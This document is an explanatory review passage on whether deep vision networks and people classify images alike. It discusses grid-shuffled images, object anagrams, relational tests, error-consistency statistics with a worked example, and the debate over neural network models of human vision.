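### People also add up local evidence

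Under Premise 3, a difference in accuracy on shuffled images means that people and networks classify images differently. But Parikh's experiments suggest that people classify jumbled images by adding up votes from single blocks, much as a BagNet does. A person and a network could both follow this rule and still differ in accuracy because one of them gets more information from the local features in each block.

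This weakens the argument for shuffled images, but it doesn't show that people and networks classify intact images in the same way. People do much better when the blocks are in their normal places, so they must be using something that shuffling removes. A network that is equally accurate on both versions may gain nothing from the normal arrangement.

The brain-imaging results suggest that category-selective cortex is itself not very sensitive to arrangement. A network that ignores arrangement might therefore still be a reasonable model of that stage of vision, even if it is a poor model of human vision as a whole.

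### What happens when relations change

A network can tolerate shuffling and still use the arrangement of parts, so a more direct test keeps the parts the same and makes the right answer depend on the relation between them.

The Error Statistics blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. A network seemed to do as well as people until the researchers swapped the relation between two parts, for example by moving the upper part below the other. People then changed their answers, but the network didn't. At least for the images in that experiment, this is better evidence that the network had learned the parts and not their relation than a grid shuffle would provide.

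Other relations have also proved difficult. Firestone discusses a study in which Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks on simple drawings of shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million.

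Firestone thinks this difference is real because the usual explanations don't apply. People and networks had the same two possible answers, the drawings were simple, and the networks had far more practice. The 2018 study tested only convolutional networks, so it can't show what later models can learn. It also doesn't show that networks ignore relations in general, because the same networks learned two other spatial relations.

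### Models that succeed on anagrams

The best models approach human accuracy on object anagrams, so they can't be ignoring the arrangement of the pieces. The argument from shuffling therefore gives no reason to think that these models differ from people. A result for one model, such as BagNet, may not hold for another, such as EVA-CLIP.

According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, models with higher configural shape scores also do better on other tests that depend on shape. This makes it less likely that these models merely exploit a quirk of the anagrams. But a similar average score shows only that models and people are similarly accurate. The claim about errors would also require them to fail on the same pictures.

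### Do people and networks fail on the same images?

Suppose that two observers each classify 100 images and are right on 80. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68. Now suppose that they actually agree on 76:

| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 68 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 8 |
| Only the first right | 16 | 12 |
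| Only the second right | 16 | 12 |

Their error consistency, the measure κ that Li and colleagues used, is then:

κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that when two observers are equally accurate, κ is the fraction of the first observer's results that the second would have to copy, producing the rest independently, to reach their level of agreement. In the example, κ is 0.25, so copying gives agreement on 25 of the 100 images, and chance gives agreement on 68% of the other 75, or 51, for a total of 76.

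A model that makes the same errors as people doesn't necessarily use the same method. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compare this to two computer programs that sort a list by different procedures but always return the same result. Low consistency between a model's errors and people's is evidence that they use different methods, provided that people agree with one another much more on the same images.

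#### The first comparisons

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen standard convolutional networks and CORnet-S. The table shows the average κ on 1,280 images whose shape and texture matched different classes.

| Comparison | κ |
|---|---|
| People with other people | 0.331 |
| People with AlexNet | 0.080 |
| People with ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| People with CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S with ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

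CORnet-S had been promoted for its fit to brain activity, but its errors were no more like people's than those of ResNet-50. The errors of any two people were more alike than those of CORnet-S and any one person.

Unequal accuracy may explain part of this gap. If one observer is right on 90% of images and the other on 50%, they can agree on at most 60%. They would agree on 50% by chance, so κ can't exceed 0.2, however similar their methods are. On these images, people mostly follow shape and ordinary networks mostly follow texture, so their accuracies differ a lot if shape counts as the right answer.

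#### Seventeen kinds of unusual image

The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models on 17 sets of images, for which people gave 85,120 answers. Each person practised on 320 undistorted images before the experiment. The results fell into two groups.

On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and images with conflicting shape and texture, people were more accurate than most models. On these images, more accurate models made errors that were more like people's. On sketches, some models trained on very large datasets agreed with people more than with standard models.

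On the other 12 sets, which included noise, rotation and changes of contrast, the best models were more accurate than people. The errors of more accurate models were no more human-like than those of less accurate ones. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people overall but had low error consistency with them. CLIP had much higher error consistency with people, and its training set was of similar size, so the amount of data alone can't explain the difference.

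Some of the contrast between the two groups may come from κ itself. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* points out that κ approaches zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, because the model then has almost no errors to compare. A model that is more accurate than people can therefore look less human only because it makes fewer mistakes.

The study also found that training data strongly affected which errors a network made. On stylised images, κ was 0.56 between an ordinary ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but the same training images. It was only 0.09 between the ordinary ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images. The errors of a network trained on shuffled images may therefore be a poor guide to the errors the same network makes after ordinary training.

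None of the 17 sets contained grid-shuffled images, so the study can't show whether people and networks fail on the same ones.

#### What has changed since 2021

Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data by repeatedly drawing random samples of the answers and recalculating the scores. People still agreed with one another more than models agreed with people, but most differences between individual models were too uncertain to support a ranking. In a similar analysis of the models that ranked highest on Brain-Score for agreement with people's errors, a version of CLIP came first and any of the next nine could have been second.

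Such comparisons need many images. In simulations with 400 images, the range of plausible values for κ was still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in the 2021 study. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%. They also suggest choosing images that people get right half the time, because κ then has the same meaning whatever a model's accuracy.

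The gap remained in tests of newer models on artificial distortions. Li and colleagues report κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 and describe the differences between people and machines as still quite large.

κ also ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a silhouette of a bear a dog and a model calls it a truck, the two count as agreeing because both are wrong. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) therefore uses a second measure as well, the share of silhouettes for which a model gives the most common answer among ten people, whether that answer is right or wrong. The study found that this agreement and accuracy can come apart. A model can get better at naming silhouettes without giving more of the answers that people give.

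### The wider dispute

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, by Bowers and colleagues, appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2023, together with replies from other researchers. It criticises both the models and how researchers test them. It calls for models that explain the results of controlled experiments, instead of models that compete to make the best predictions.

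A model may give the same answers as people while using different cues, because cues usually occur together in photographs. A wolf's fur nearly always appears with a wolf's shape, so a network that uses only fur may give the same answers as a person who uses shape. An experiment can separate the two cues by changing one and keeping the other. Grid shuffling is meant to change only the arrangement of an image, but it also adds seams and cuts through parts.

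Some of the replies accept much of the criticism. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) argues that the mismatch with human vision is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate, but that better training data and learning algorithms can fix it. Slagter (2023) thinks part of the problem is treating perception as driven mainly by the image. She argues that human perception is active and guided by people's knowledge and goals. If so, training a network on more photographs might not be enough to make it classify as people do.

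Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend deep networks as a general framework for psychology. They argue that these models can represent a great deal, can be extended by researchers, and can be used to study individual phenomena and the broader organisation of the mind. On this view, a network's failure to use arrangement is a reason to improve the model and doesn't count against the whole approach. The large differences between networks on anagrams support this view, since they show that not all deep networks are insensitive to arrangement.

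Researchers may also be biased in either direction when they choose and interpret tests. Error Statistics quotes researchers who think that peer review rewards studies that emphasise similarities between people and networks. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of the opposite bias, "anthropofabulation", or judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Claims that people can't recognise shuffled images are open to this criticism if nobody has tested people on those images. Firestone adds that a small child would almost certainly get a low behavioural score on Brain-Score despite having a human brain.

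### Training on human similarity judgements

Another response to the dispute is to train networks to match people directly. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which appeared in *Nature* in 2025. They used a task in which people pick the odd one out of several images. A person who sees a cat, a dog and a chair and picks the chair has in effect judged the cat and dog to be more similar to each other than either is to the chair.

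People judge similarity at several levels, from narrow categories such as pet dogs to broad ones such as animals. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* reports that machine learning systems often fail to capture these levels. The researchers therefore trained a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgements and used their method, AligNet, to bring other vision models' judgements closer to people's. Google DeepMind (2025), which took part in the research, reports that this made the models more robust and better at generalising.

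This is evidence that training can make a model's representations more human-like, but grid shuffling tests a different kind of similarity. A network can learn that wolves and elephants are both animals without recognising either by the arrangement of its parts. It also can't learn from these judgements how people respond to shuffled images unless some of the images are shuffled. A network could match people's judgements of intact photographs and still give the same answer to both pictures in an anagram.

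### Checking what a unit or heat map responds to

The difference between parts and whole objects also matters to researchers who try to explain how a network works. They often look for the images that most strongly activate a unit, or make heat maps of the pixels that most influenced an answer. *Beyond accuracy* notes that some of these visualisations have proved misleading.

A unit that responds strongly to photographs of dogs and weakly to everything else may be responding to fur, ears and noses in any arrangement, so calling it a dog detector can be misleading. A heat map can mislead in the same way. If every patch of fur adds evidence for "dog", the map may cover the whole animal even though the network never combines the patches into a shape.

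Shuffling is a simple way to check whether a unit's activity or a heat map depends on the normal arrangement of an image. For a unit, a researcher would measure its average activity on intact images of dogs, on the same images after a grid shuffle, and on shuffled images of other objects. If the averages were 10, 9 and 2, the unit would keep (9 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 88%, of its preference for dogs without the normal arrangement. For a heat map, the researcher would make a map of the shuffled image, move the map's blocks back to their original places, and compare the result with the map of the intact image. A close match would suggest that the evidence comes from the blocks themselves.

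If shuffling lowers the unit's activity, the cause may be the seams or the damage to parts such as eyes. Adding the seams to an intact image, as Burgert and colleagues did, would help separate these explanations. Strong activity after a shuffle does not prove that arrangement has no influence, because the unit may already be close to its maximum. Testing the unit on object anagrams would help, because a unit that responds to whole wolves should be more active when the pieces form a wolf than when the same pieces form an elephant.
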